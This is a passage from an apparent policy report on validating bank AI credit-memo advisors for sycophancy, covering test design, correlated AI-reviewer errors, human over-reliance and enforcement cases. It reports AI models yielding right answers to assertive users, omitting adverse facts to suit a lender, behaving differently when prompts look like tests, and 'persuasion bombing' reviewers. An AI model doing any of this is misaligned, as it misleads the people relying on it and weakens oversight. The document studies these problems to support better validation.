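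The formula assumes that pairs are independent, but four questions about one borrower may not be, because an assistant that misreads the accounts may get all four wrong. If answers on the same file have a correlation of 0.3, the bank would need 1 + (3 × 0.3) = 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 205. Using one question per file avoids this correlation. Running a question ten times gives a better estimate of how the assistant handles that question, but doesn't add nine new pairs.

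Testing five pressures also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 23%. Lowering each test's chance to 1% brings the total back to about 5%, but raises the number of pairs required from 108 to 161.

A test of this size can also miss smaller faults. If answers changed from right to wrong in 7% of pairs and from wrong to right in 2%, a test with 108 pairs would detect the five-point drop only about 40% of the time, so finding no significant difference would be a poor reason to release the assistant.

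Some answers need a stricter standard. If the assistant also tells lenders whether a loan would exceed the legal limit on lending to one borrower, a single harmful flip could lead the bank to break the law. Suppose the bank runs 300 trials on such questions and sees no flips. If the true flip rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

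This calculation assumes that the 300 trials are independent and resemble the questions lenders ask, and that the grader catches every flip. If the bank had asked about only 30 loans, ten times each, and the ten answers always matched, it would effectively have 30 trials and the bound would be 9.5%. One flip in 300 independent trials raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%. A good assistant could also easily fail this standard. With a true flip rate of 0.5%, it would get through 300 trials without a flip only 22% of the time.

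The test files are a sample, and all these figures concern the wider population of loans. NIST's report on statistics for AI testing (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as Executive Gov explains. It uses statistical models to estimate how hard each question is and to split the variation in scores into its sources. A bank could use such a model to learn whether its assistant gives in to users a little on every file or badly on a few.

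### From test plan to finding

The validators of the credit-memo assistant choose 170 files, slightly more than the formula requires for five pressures. Before testing, the bank decides that no pressure may lower accuracy by more than five percentage points in memos for the credit committee, but sets no limit for routine emails. The validators use the first run of each prompt for the significance tests, and ten runs to estimate how often lenders would encounter the fault.

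On the neutral prompt, the assistant answers 150 of the 170 questions correctly, or 88%. The invented results below show what happens under pressure.

| Pressure | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall in accuracy (points) | Against the five-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 7 | 8 | −0.6 | Within it |
| Stated opinion | 14 | 5 | 5.3 | Too close to call |
| Head of lending's opinion | 17 | 5 | 7.1 | Too close to call |
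| Long conversation | 26 | 5 | 12.4 | Over it |
| Stored preferences | 31 | 4 | 15.9 | Over it |

The last column accounts for the margin of error. With stored preferences, the true fall is probably between 9 and 22 points, so even the low end of that range is over the limit. With the head of lending's opinion, the range is 2 to 12 points, so the validators need more files to decide. The seven harmful flips after a refutation are less worrying given that eight answers changed in the other direction. Running the neutral prompt a second time would show how many such changes occur by chance.

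In 80 of the files, the lender also supplied evidence that should have changed the answer, and the assistant failed to update in 14. The validators write the following finding:

> This finding is high severity. The assistant's accuracy falls from 88% to 72% when lender profiles are on, and the limit for committee memos is a fall of five points. In 24 of the 31 drafts that turned wrong, the text did not disclose that the lender's preferences had influenced it. The head of lending must switch off profiles for credit memos and propose a remedy for long conversations. The head of model risk will block release until the validators have retested both.

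Naming the head of model risk gives the finding the "organizational standing and influence" that the definition of effective challenge requires. The bank could estimate how many wrong memos to expect from the number its lenders submit. If they submit 3,000 memos a year and hold a mistaken view on an important point in one out of ten, a 21% rate of harmful flips (31 out of 150) would produce about 60 wrong memos a year. The one-in-ten figure is a guess that the bank could improve by using its chat logs.

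Switching off profiles is simple. For long conversations, the lending division first proposes a standing instruction telling the assistant to keep its original analysis. In the retest, harmful flips fall from 26 to 11, but missed updates rise from 14 to 29 out of 80. The validators reject the change because the controls show that the assistant now more often fails to update when it should. The division then proposes that lenders generate the final draft in a new conversation containing only the documents, and the validators test that too. They use some new files each time, because the division could adjust its instructions until the old questions pass without fixing anything else.

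### Questions without a right answer

The strongest objection to this design is that much of a credit memo is judgement. No expert can say for certain whether a borrower's management is credible, so there is no reference answer to check the assistant's against.

A bank can still test whether the judgement depends on the lender's opinion. One lender writes that she believes in the management, another that she doubts it, and both ask for a draft memo from the same file. Credit officers who don't know which lender asked then rate how risky each memo makes the loan look, from 1 to 5. If the two drafts differ by 1.2 points on average, while two drafts from the neutral prompt differ by 0.3, most of the gap comes from the lenders' opinions. A memo whose conclusion depends on the lender's opinion is of little use to the committee, even though the test doesn't show which draft is right.

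The bank can also set reference answers for the facts behind a judgement. Before the test, credit officers list the adverse facts that any fair memo on the file should mention, such as the finance chief's departure. If the neutral draft includes seven of eight such facts and the enthusiastic lender's draft includes four, the validators have measured a harmful omission without deciding whether management is credible.

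The test should vary how users word their opinions, including both questions ("Isn't the new team impressive?") and assertions ("The new team is impressive"). Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy.

### Unannounced changes and cost

A supplier can replace the model the day after the bank finishes testing. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, but the bank also needs its own way to detect a change. It could run the same 40 pairs every night, five times each, and compare the results with earlier ones. This needs fewer questions than the full test because it only has to detect a change on those 40 files, not support a conclusion about all loans.

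If wrong answers to the user-view prompts normally run at 10% and an update raises them to 25%, 200 answers a night would usually reveal the change on the first night. The false-alarm rate must be low. At 5%, a nightly test would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore it. At 0.1%, it would raise about one in three years. Any alarm, or any planned change to the model, instructions, memory or document search, should trigger the full test. Some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so the prompts should look like lenders' ordinary messages, including the typing errors.

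The nightly questions pass through the supplier's computers, so the bank can't keep them completely secret. But it can replace a few each month and forbid the supplier to train on them.

The full test takes a lot of staff time by the standards of model validation. If two experts each spend an hour and a half on each of 170 files, they need 510 hours, about ten times the 50 hours per model available to a team with 10,000 hours and 200 models. The 10,200 answers to the neutral and pressured prompts cost much less than the experts' time, perhaps $5,000 at 50 cents each. Later tests need fewer expert hours because the bank can reuse most of the reference answers. A small bank could test only one or two pressures, or share questions with other banks that rent the same product, as long as it runs them on its own version with its own instructions.

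The loans at stake determine whether the cost is reasonable. At $100 an hour, the experts and the answers together cost about $56,000. A bank that loses 40% of a bad $5 million loan loses $2 million, so the test would pay for itself if it had even a 3% chance of preventing one such loss. A large bank could easily justify that cost for an assistant that drafts most of its credit memos, but would struggle to justify it for one that only edits emails.

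## Whether the challengers stay independent when they use AI themselves

If a bank's challengers rely on AI models much like the one they are challenging, separate reporting lines do not keep them independent and so are not enough to support the fourth premise. The bank can recover much of the lost independence by controlling the information it gives the reviewing model and by recording the model's objections before anyone disputes them.

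Suppose a furniture maker applying for a loan has just lost its largest customer, and the lender's AI advisor leaves this out of the credit memo. A validator checking the advisor asks another AI model whether the memo is complete, and an examiner later uses a third model to review the same loan file. These people have different managers, and the examiner has a different employer, so they pass the usual tests of independence. But all three models may overlook the lost customer. The validator's model may also notice it but drop the point when the lender objects, or the validator may accept a clean AI review without opening the file. These failures need different remedies.

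### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

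In the same study, some models graded others. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because they accepted wrong answers when they made the same mistake themselves. A bank that uses a supplier's best model to grade an advisor built on the supplier's cheaper one would probably overestimate the advisor's accuracy.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right in 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

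**Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. If the lender, the validator and the examiner each used one of these models, their agreement would be little stronger evidence than a single model's answer. Changing supplier would hardly help, because the leading models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three of Google's models were.

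The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, which limits their use as reviewers. If an advisor answers 920 of 1,000 two-option questions correctly, a second leading model with the same accuracy would disagree with about 32 of the 80 wrong answers and 32 of the right ones. A small open model would catch about 44 wrong answers but also object to about 300 right ones, so someone would have to read nearly 350 objections to find the 44 that are correct.

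Taking a majority vote among many models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so correct answers were sometimes outvoted. A bank that uses several models should look into their disagreements instead of settling them by majority.

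These studies used questions with fixed answers, whereas a reviewer of a credit memo has to notice what is wrong in a longer text. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) came closer to that task by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

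The mixed pair's result is weaker support for using a different model than it looks, because the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no improvement on Claude reviewing its own work. Song also found that the records for the same-model reviews were incomplete, and excluded one run whose origin was doubtful. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so a clean report from two AI reviewers is weak evidence that a document is sound.

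The lender's opinion usually reaches the validator's model through the memo. If the validator pastes in a memo that calls falling sales "a temporary dip" and asks for comments, the model starts from the lender's framing. Using the same model as the lender does not by itself spread the lender's opinion, because a sycophantic model tends to agree with whoever is using it.

### A reviewing model that gives way

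AI models are better at comparing two arguments than at defending their own answer when a user disagrees. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) showed this with eight models and multiple-choice questions from five collections. It used questions on which another model had given a different answer from the tested model, and presented that rival answer in several ways. In the judge version, the tested model saw both answers side by side and chose between them. In the others, the rival answer came as a user's reply. The table gives averages across the eight models.

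| How the rival answer arrived | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with the model as judge | 31% | 56% | 25 |
| Reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 |
| Reply with the answer only, formally worded | 16% | 32% | 15 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is…" | 43% | 65% | 22 |
| "The answer should be…" | 76% | 93% | 17 |

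The models abandoned three-quarters of their right answers when met with an assertion that gave no reasons, far more than when given a full argument. A busy head of lending might send a validator just such an assertion. If the validator's AI has correctly put a borrower's debt at 4.6 times earnings and the validator types in "the ratio should be 3.8", the AI may well withdraw the finding.

The judge version gave the best net result but was still far from reliable, since the models gave up 31% of their right answers. It corrected fewer wrong answers than most of the conversational versions, and GPT-4o mini did worse as a judge than under a full rebuttal. Kim and Khashabi chose questions that had already divided the models, so the rates would probably be lower on easy ones. Developers have since released much better models, but newer models also gave way to a persistent user in Tang and colleagues'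 longer conversations, so a validator should not assume that the problem has gone away.

### A person who stops checking

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition and deliberation. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles whose obvious answer tends to be wrong. They could consult an AI assistant, which sometimes gave a faulty answer.

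Futurism reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted an AI assistant followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that across all three experiments, participants accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. People who trusted AI more accepted its faulty reasoning more often.

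A validator has more expertise than these participants and more to lose from a mistake. But the puzzles were short and had definite answers, so they were much easier to check than an AI's review of a 60-page loan file.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for a correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This raised the rate at which they rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The result supports the 2011 guidance's emphasis on rewarding validators for critical reviews, which the agencies dropped in 2026. Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it can't show which mattered more. Immediate feedback is harder for a bank to provide than money, since a bad loan may take years to default.

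*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported growing concern about automation complacency, in which workers miss the errors of an AI that is usually right. In American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*, Trevor Barran, who runs a company that connects businesses with specialty lenders, said he sometimes hears executives say "the LLM said I should do this". Complacency is likely to grow as models improve, because a reviewer who finds an error in one draft out of five has much more reason to keep looking than one who finds an error in one out of 200.

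### Professionals who push back

Some people do check a model's answers, but the conversation can then mislead them. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used a language model to solve business problems. When the consultants questioned its analysis, the model produced more arguments for it instead of reconsidering, with appeals to logic, credibility and emotion, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that the model also flooded users with data they hadn't requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* reports this pattern in all 132 validation attempts, which is surprisingly uniform for a language model.

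The study undermines one common form of human review, in which a person questions the AI until its explanations seem satisfactory. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went further and told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised," which is too broad as a general conclusion. A model should defend a correct answer, and a reviewer who recalculates a ratio from the accounts does not depend on the model's arguments.

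Models yielded to users in one experiment and argued harder in another, perhaps because the users typed different things. Kim and Khashabi's simulated users named a rival answer, which the model could adopt, while the consultants checked facts and pointed out inconsistencies as well as disagreeing. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different tasks and measured different things. Whether the model yields or argues, the reviewer learns too little about whether the original answer was right. A validator who suspects an error should check the source documents, or put the question to a fresh session, before continuing the argument.

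### What supervisors and bankers have said

These concerns have reached the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose staff help supervise many of the largest US banking groups. Its annual conference on culture in financial services, held on 6 October 2026, focused on technology. The agenda for the *2026 Governance & Culture Reform Conference* (2026) put Steve Shaw, who worked on the cognitive surrender experiments, on a panel about AI culture and ethics with Jose Placido, head of BNP Paribas's US business, and Ross Overline of Scholars of Finance. Another panel discussed how AI affects behaviour and incentives at work, and Alex Chesterfield, who directs work on human-AI collaboration at Salesforce, gave a presentation.

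*Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) reported warnings from bank leaders and academics that AI programs reinforce bad decisions and reduce diversity of thought. On 3 December the New York Fed published its own lessons from the day in *AI and Organizational Culture* (Collins-Garcia, Fitzpatrick and Imm, 2026), which treats AI as reshaping culture, judgement, accountability and leadership in financial firms.

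Treating sycophancy as a matter of culture helps cover how people challenge one another, which model guidance leaves out. But a culture programme would not measure whether a particular AI advisor tends to agree with its users. A conference also places no duty on banks, and the New York Fed notes that the material on its event page does not necessarily represent its views.

Supervisors use AI themselves. The OCC states in a footnote that AI helped it prepare its November framework for examiners, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote doesn't identify the model or the passages AI helped write. Human review here is much the same control as a lender's signature on an AI-drafted memo, and outsiders can't tell how closely the human checked. The risk is fairly small when AI helps draft a general document, but it would be greater if examiners used AI to assess a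 bank's validation report, because the bank's staff wrote the report and want the examiner to think well of it.

Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook said in a July 2025 speech (Federal Reserve, 2025) that AI helped the Fed's staff with writing, coding and research but not with setting monetary policy. Governor Christopher Waller has since described training staff and setting explicit expectations for AI use, according to Banking Dive. He saw the main difficulty as getting people to adopt the tools and use them to produce results. An employer that encourages adoption also needs to reward staff who find the tools' mistakes. Otherwise, staff will have a clearer reason to use AI than to question it.

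### The case for AI challengers

Quantitative analysts disagree about whether AI should validate models. Risk.net's *Bot's job?* reports that some doubt it can, while supervisors "cautiously welcome" the idea. The evidence on shared errors and yielding supports the doubters, but there is also a good case for AI reviewers.

AI reviewers are cheap. At 50 cents a review, two AI reviews of each of 3,000 credit memos would cost $3,000. A credit officer who spent half an hour on each memo at $100 an hour would cost $150,000, and most banks would have officers read only a sample. An AI reviewer also treats the last memo of the day the same way as the first. A junior analyst may hesitate to criticise a deal that the head of lending likes, but an AI has no career to protect, and a bank can instruct it to list the five most serious weaknesses in every memo.

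Like any devil's advocate, the AI will then object even to an excellent memo. A validator can test whether its objections mean anything by giving it a mix of sound memos and memos with known flaws. If it raises a serious objection to 90% of the flawed memos and 85% of the sound ones, an objection is almost no evidence of a flaw. If it objects to 90% of the flawed memos but only 20% of the sound ones, an objection is well worth investigating.

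The dispute may matter less once a bank separates tasks by how easily people can check the results. An AI reviewer can recalculate ratios, trace figures to the accounts and write hundreds of test prompts, and a person can check samples of that work against the documents. AI is a poor choice for deciding whether a borrower's management is credible or whether the bank should restrict an advisor, because its mistakes there are hard to spot.

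### What would make an AI challenger independent

The evidence supports choosing a capable AI reviewer, preferably from another developer, and then measuring how many errors it shares with the advisor. This is probably a more valuable safeguard than just using a different model. A few hundred questions with known answers would be enough for a rough estimate of the shared errors.

Hiding the user's view matters more for sycophancy, because a reviewing model can't lean toward an opinion it hasn't seen. In the furniture maker's case, the validator would give the model the accounts, the customer contracts and the loan terms, but not the memo or the lender's messages. The model would list the facts that could threaten repayment, and the validator would compare that list with the memo. If the lender has real new evidence, such as a signed contract with a replacement customer, it would go into the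 file without her commentary.

Song tested a related restriction by withholding the original request from the reviewing models. This raised the two weaker models' scores by two to three points and left GPT-5.4's about the same, but Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The request also contained a specification rather than an opinion, so the result provides little evidence about sycophancy. The large gaps between neutral and user-view prompts in the financial experiments are better evidence for this safeguard.

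The bank should also record the AI's objection before the lender or the advisor's owner can respond, in a log neither can edit. The owner then replies in writing. If the validator wants AI help weighing the reply, she opens a new session and presents both positions without saying whose they are. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that this will protect more correct findings than continuing the conversation, but by no means all of them. An examiner can also use the log to see which objections the bank dropped and who dropped them.

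Finally, a person must have the authority to act. An AI reviewer may have the expertise that effective challenge requires, and it may be fairly independent, but it cannot block a release or answer to an examiner for having allowed one. The person who can do both should briefly write down her own view of the file before reading the AI's review. Otherwise she may keep the formal authority while the AI in effect makes the decision.

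The bank can also plant known errors in some of the AI reviews she receives and tell her the same day which ones she missed. This would give her the feedback that helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. In the earlier example, two leading models both got 48 of 1,000 answers wrong. If the rates from the puzzles carried over, a reviewer without incentives or feedback would catch about 10 of those errors, and one with both would catch about 20. The bank could use the planted errors to measure how often its own reviewers catch mistakes, and use that rate instead of the one from the puzzles.

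## What enforcement and failure cases show

A finding about a flawed model often changes nothing until somebody has lost money. In the four cases below, people inside or outside the firm had good reason to question a risk measure or model, and in most cases they had time to act. These cases count against the fifth premise, that a finding leads to change. But the evidence is skewed toward failures, because authorities publish them, while a bank that quietly repairs a model after its validators object leaves no public record.

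| Case | Did the result lean the way its owners wanted? | How long the flaw lasted | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Yes | About three months | Fines of about $920 million, 20 months after the bank approved the model |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2022–23 | Yes | 11 months, until the bank failed | Formal criticism after seven months |
| Credit Suisse, 2020–21 | Partly | About a year, until the client defaulted | Fines of about $388 million, 28 months after the default |
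| Two Sigma, 2019–23 | Yes, for one employee, according to a later allegation | More than four years | Penalties of $90 million, 17 months after the repair |

### JPMorgan's halved risk figure

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, breached its limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A 95% value-at-risk of $100 million means the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. At the end of the month the bank approved a new value-at-risk model, and the office's reported figure fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, and the traders kept enlarging their bets on companies' credit, which eventually lost more than $6 billion.

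At one step, the new model's spreadsheet mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation gives 10/105, or 9.5%, and the faulty one gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The mistake made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

A review group from outside the office had examined the model. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that the reviewers noticed staff copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office still hadn't done so when the losses came to light. The reviewers also never compared the new model's results with the old one's, because they assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. The office had pressed them to hurry, and the task force found some evidence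 that they did. They had a separate reporting line and relevant skills, but not enough standing to make the office wait. A Senate subcommittee later criticised the OCC for failing to investigate when the reported risk suddenly fell.

The mistake seems to have been an accident, but the office had much less reason to look hard at a model that halved its risk figure than at one that doubled it. The 2011 guidance, issued nine months earlier, had warned that users seldom challenge convenient results.

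### Silicon Valley Bank's patient depositors

Silicon Valley Bank held long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It used a model to estimate how much a rise would reduce the present value of its assets minus its liabilities, and for years the estimated loss had occasionally exceeded the bank's own limit. In April 2022 the bank changed the model to assume that depositors would keep their money in the bank longer.

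For example, a simplified bank might have $100 of bonds and $90 of deposits. If rates rise by two percentage points, bonds with a duration of five years lose about $10. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and more so the longer they stay. If the bank assumes its deposits have a duration of two years, they offset $3.60 of the loss, leaving $6.40. Assuming four years instead raises the offset to $7.20 and cuts the estimated loss by more than half, to $2.80, even though the bank has not sold any bonds.

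The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, concluded that the bank had little support for its new assumption that deposits would stay longer. The deposits were recent, so the bank had little history to judge them by, and rising rates normally make depositors leave sooner. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Fed examiners formally criticised its interest rate modelling that November. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days, and the bank failed.

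Silicon Valley Bank is the clearest of the four examples of people adjusting a model to get the answer they wanted. It also shows how little a supervisor's criticism can achieve. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. It quotes Barr's judgement that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk* reports that the Fed's inspector general also concluded that examiners should have looked more closely at how rising rates affected the bank's bonds.

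Officials still disagree about the lessons. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to examine the failure again. Senators questioned the firm's ties to Randal Quarles, a former vice chair, in a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Earlier reviews had partly blamed the failure on Quarles's 2019 deregulation. By July the firm had reportedly asked for two extensions, according to a second letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

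### Credit Suisse and Two Sigma

Credit Suisse lent money to Archegos, a family investment firm that made large, concentrated bets on a few shares. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, the bank lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board, found that one of the bank's measures of potential loss on Archegos had exceeded its limit more than tenfold in 2020. The measure had detected the risk, but staff discussed the breaches for months without making Archegos post enough collateral or reduce its positions. They also judged Archegos against a milder market scenario, called "Bad Week", instead of the bank's usual "Severe Equity Crash". If an AI advisor failed a sycophancy test, a bank could likewise leave the model unchanged and switch to a more convenient test, such as one in which users only ask "are you sure?"

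Two Sigma is an investment firm, not a bank, so effective challenge guidance does not apply to it. Too many of its employees could alter its trading models without approval. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, found that employees had recognised this weakness by March 2019 but that the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. In the meantime, one researcher made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. As a result, some clients' funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others $165 million less, which the firm repaid. The SEC alleged later in 2025 that the researcher had made the changes to increase his own pay. The SEC also objected to separation agreements that had departing employees state that they had not complained to a government agency, which could have discouraged them from reporting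 weaknesses like this one.

In all four cases, people made the models or the tests more convenient, and they left records, such as a model approval or a revised assumption, that investigators could later date and question. None of the models adapted to its user's opinion by itself. A sycophantic AI advisor can do this without anyone deciding to change it, and a bank that keeps no logs will have no record that the advice shifted.

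### Banks' risk models across thousands of loans

Two statistical studies avoid the problem of looking only at disasters. Both concern rules that let large banks use their own estimates of borrowers' default risk to calculate their capital requirements. Lower estimates reduce the requirements, so the banks benefit from optimistic models.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied large US loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank estimated the same borrower's chance of default, so differences between the banks could not come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates. Across a bank's portfolio, estimated default risk differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to raise the measured capital ratio on those loans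 by up to a third. A ratio of 9%, for example, would become 12% without any new capital. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, which suggests that they priced the loans using information missing from the official estimates.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, examines German banks, which began moving their loans to model-based rules in 2007. The banks moved one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under the new and old rules in the same period. An early version of the paper reported that the banks' models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans under the new rules defaulted more often, although the models assigned them less risk. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they probably knew about the risk that the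 models left out.

These banks had to validate their models and get supervisors' approval to use them for calculating capital. The studies are therefore strong evidence that ordinary validation can miss a bias that suits the bank, even when a model produces numbers that can be checked against outcomes. They are weaker evidence about AI advisors, because the bias came from choices the bank's staff made while building or applying a model and did not vary with who was using it.

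Plosser and Santos's method applies better to AI advisors than their result does. They held the borrower constant and varied the bank, as a sycophancy test holds the loan file constant and varies the lender's opinion. US supervisors already review large loans shared by several banks. They could also compare the banks' credit memos to check whether the banks most eager to lend have the most favourable AI-drafted analysis of the same company.

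### Actions over AI so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have taken public action against a bank over a generative AI advisor. Examiners could still have criticised a bank's advisor privately, because matters requiring attention (MRAs) are confidential.

The nearest US precedent is a $2.5 million settlement over a lender's scoring model, which the Massachusetts attorney general announced in July 2025 with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI models for unfair outcomes, and that one model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It also objected that Earnest had trained its models on its staff's discretionary decisions. Earnest agreed to test its models and report to the state.

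The case shows that an authority can act on a missing test without waiting for the lender to get into financial trouble. But the case relied on identifiable applicants whom the model had disadvantaged. A sycophantic credit memo usually harms the bank itself, and the borrower who gets the loan is unlikely to complain.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general also wrote to 13 technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to object to "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for safety before release, allow independent audits, and separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. They were mainly concerned about harm to children and vulnerable people who confide in chatbots, but several of the companies also supply banks, and any fix to a shared model could reach a bank's advisor. The letter is only a warning, however, and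 a model that stops encouraging delusions may still accept a lender's sales forecast.

Federal regulators are also paying more attention to AI in banking. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who described regulators' efforts to contain the risks. State attorneys general want more scrutiny. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that they had asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance.

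### The powers that remain

Since the April 2026 guidance gives examiners almost no basis for criticising an advisor, they must turn to more general powers.

Congress lets bank regulators order a bank to stop any "unsafe or unsound practice" but never defined the term. In 1966, a federal official, John Horne, described it to Congress as conduct contrary to accepted standards of prudent operation that could expose the bank to abnormal risk or loss, and courts have often used his description. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) replaced this with a narrower definition for the banks they supervise. The two agencies give poor underwriting as an example of conduct that can still qualify, so in principle they could act against a bank whose AI advisor led it to approve many bad loans.

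The older standard still applies to bank officers and directors. The agencies had proposed to apply the new definition to them too, but dropped the idea because one person can rarely cause material harm to a large bank. The agencies could therefore find it easier to act against an executive who knew about a serious fault in an AI advisor and suppressed the finding than against the bank, though removing the executive from the industry would require further proof of misconduct and culpability.

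An examiner can issue an MRA over an actual violation of banking law without showing that it threatens the bank's finances. In the earlier example, where an advisor wrongly assures a lender that a legal lending limit does not apply, this would be possible once the bank has made the loan. The OCC and FDIC say they will reserve these MRAs for substantive violations, such as those that form a pattern or have more than a minimal effect on customers. An advisor that gives several lenders the same wrong reassurance could easily produce a pattern.

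The interagency standards on safety and soundness call for prudent underwriting, but they don't count as banking law for the purpose of a matter requiring attention (MRA) because the agencies treat them as guidelines. A poorly argued credit memo that departs from them therefore does not support an MRA by itself.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, in loans to businesses as well as individuals. Suppose a loan officer expresses more doubt about businesses owned by women, and the AI advisor writes harsher memos about them as a result. Testing the advisor with pairs of prompts that differ only in the officer's remark would show that it passed her prejudice on to the credit committee.

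Federal examiners have become less able to find this kind of problem. They no longer look for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms a protected group without intent to discriminate. A group of Democratic senators objected that the change "ties examiners' hands", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Hearing, Senate Democrats Press Banking Regulators on Civil Rights Safeguards* (2026). Banks with more than $10 billion in assets also answer to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on consumer law, but Fortune (2025) described that agency as effectively not operating. State attorneys general can fill part of the gap, as the one in Massachusetts did, but consumer law offers little help when an advisor merely agrees with a lender who is wrong about a manufacturer's cash flow.

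### A higher bar for criticism

Since late 2025, all three federal agencies have made it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. The Federal Reserve issued new principles for its supervisors in October 2025 and has revised them twice. The OCC and FDIC proposed a joint rule that month and adopted it in August 2026. The rule took effect on 2 November, two days before the OCC published its AI framework for examiners.

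| | Federal Reserve | OCC and FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement action over an unsafe practice | "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the bank's finances | Material financial harm is "likely", or has already happened |
| MRA | "significant probability of significant harm", or significant actual harm | Material financial harm "could reasonably be expected", or has already happened |
| Weakness below that level | Non-binding observation | Non-binding observation |
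| Legal form | Internal guidance | Binding regulation |

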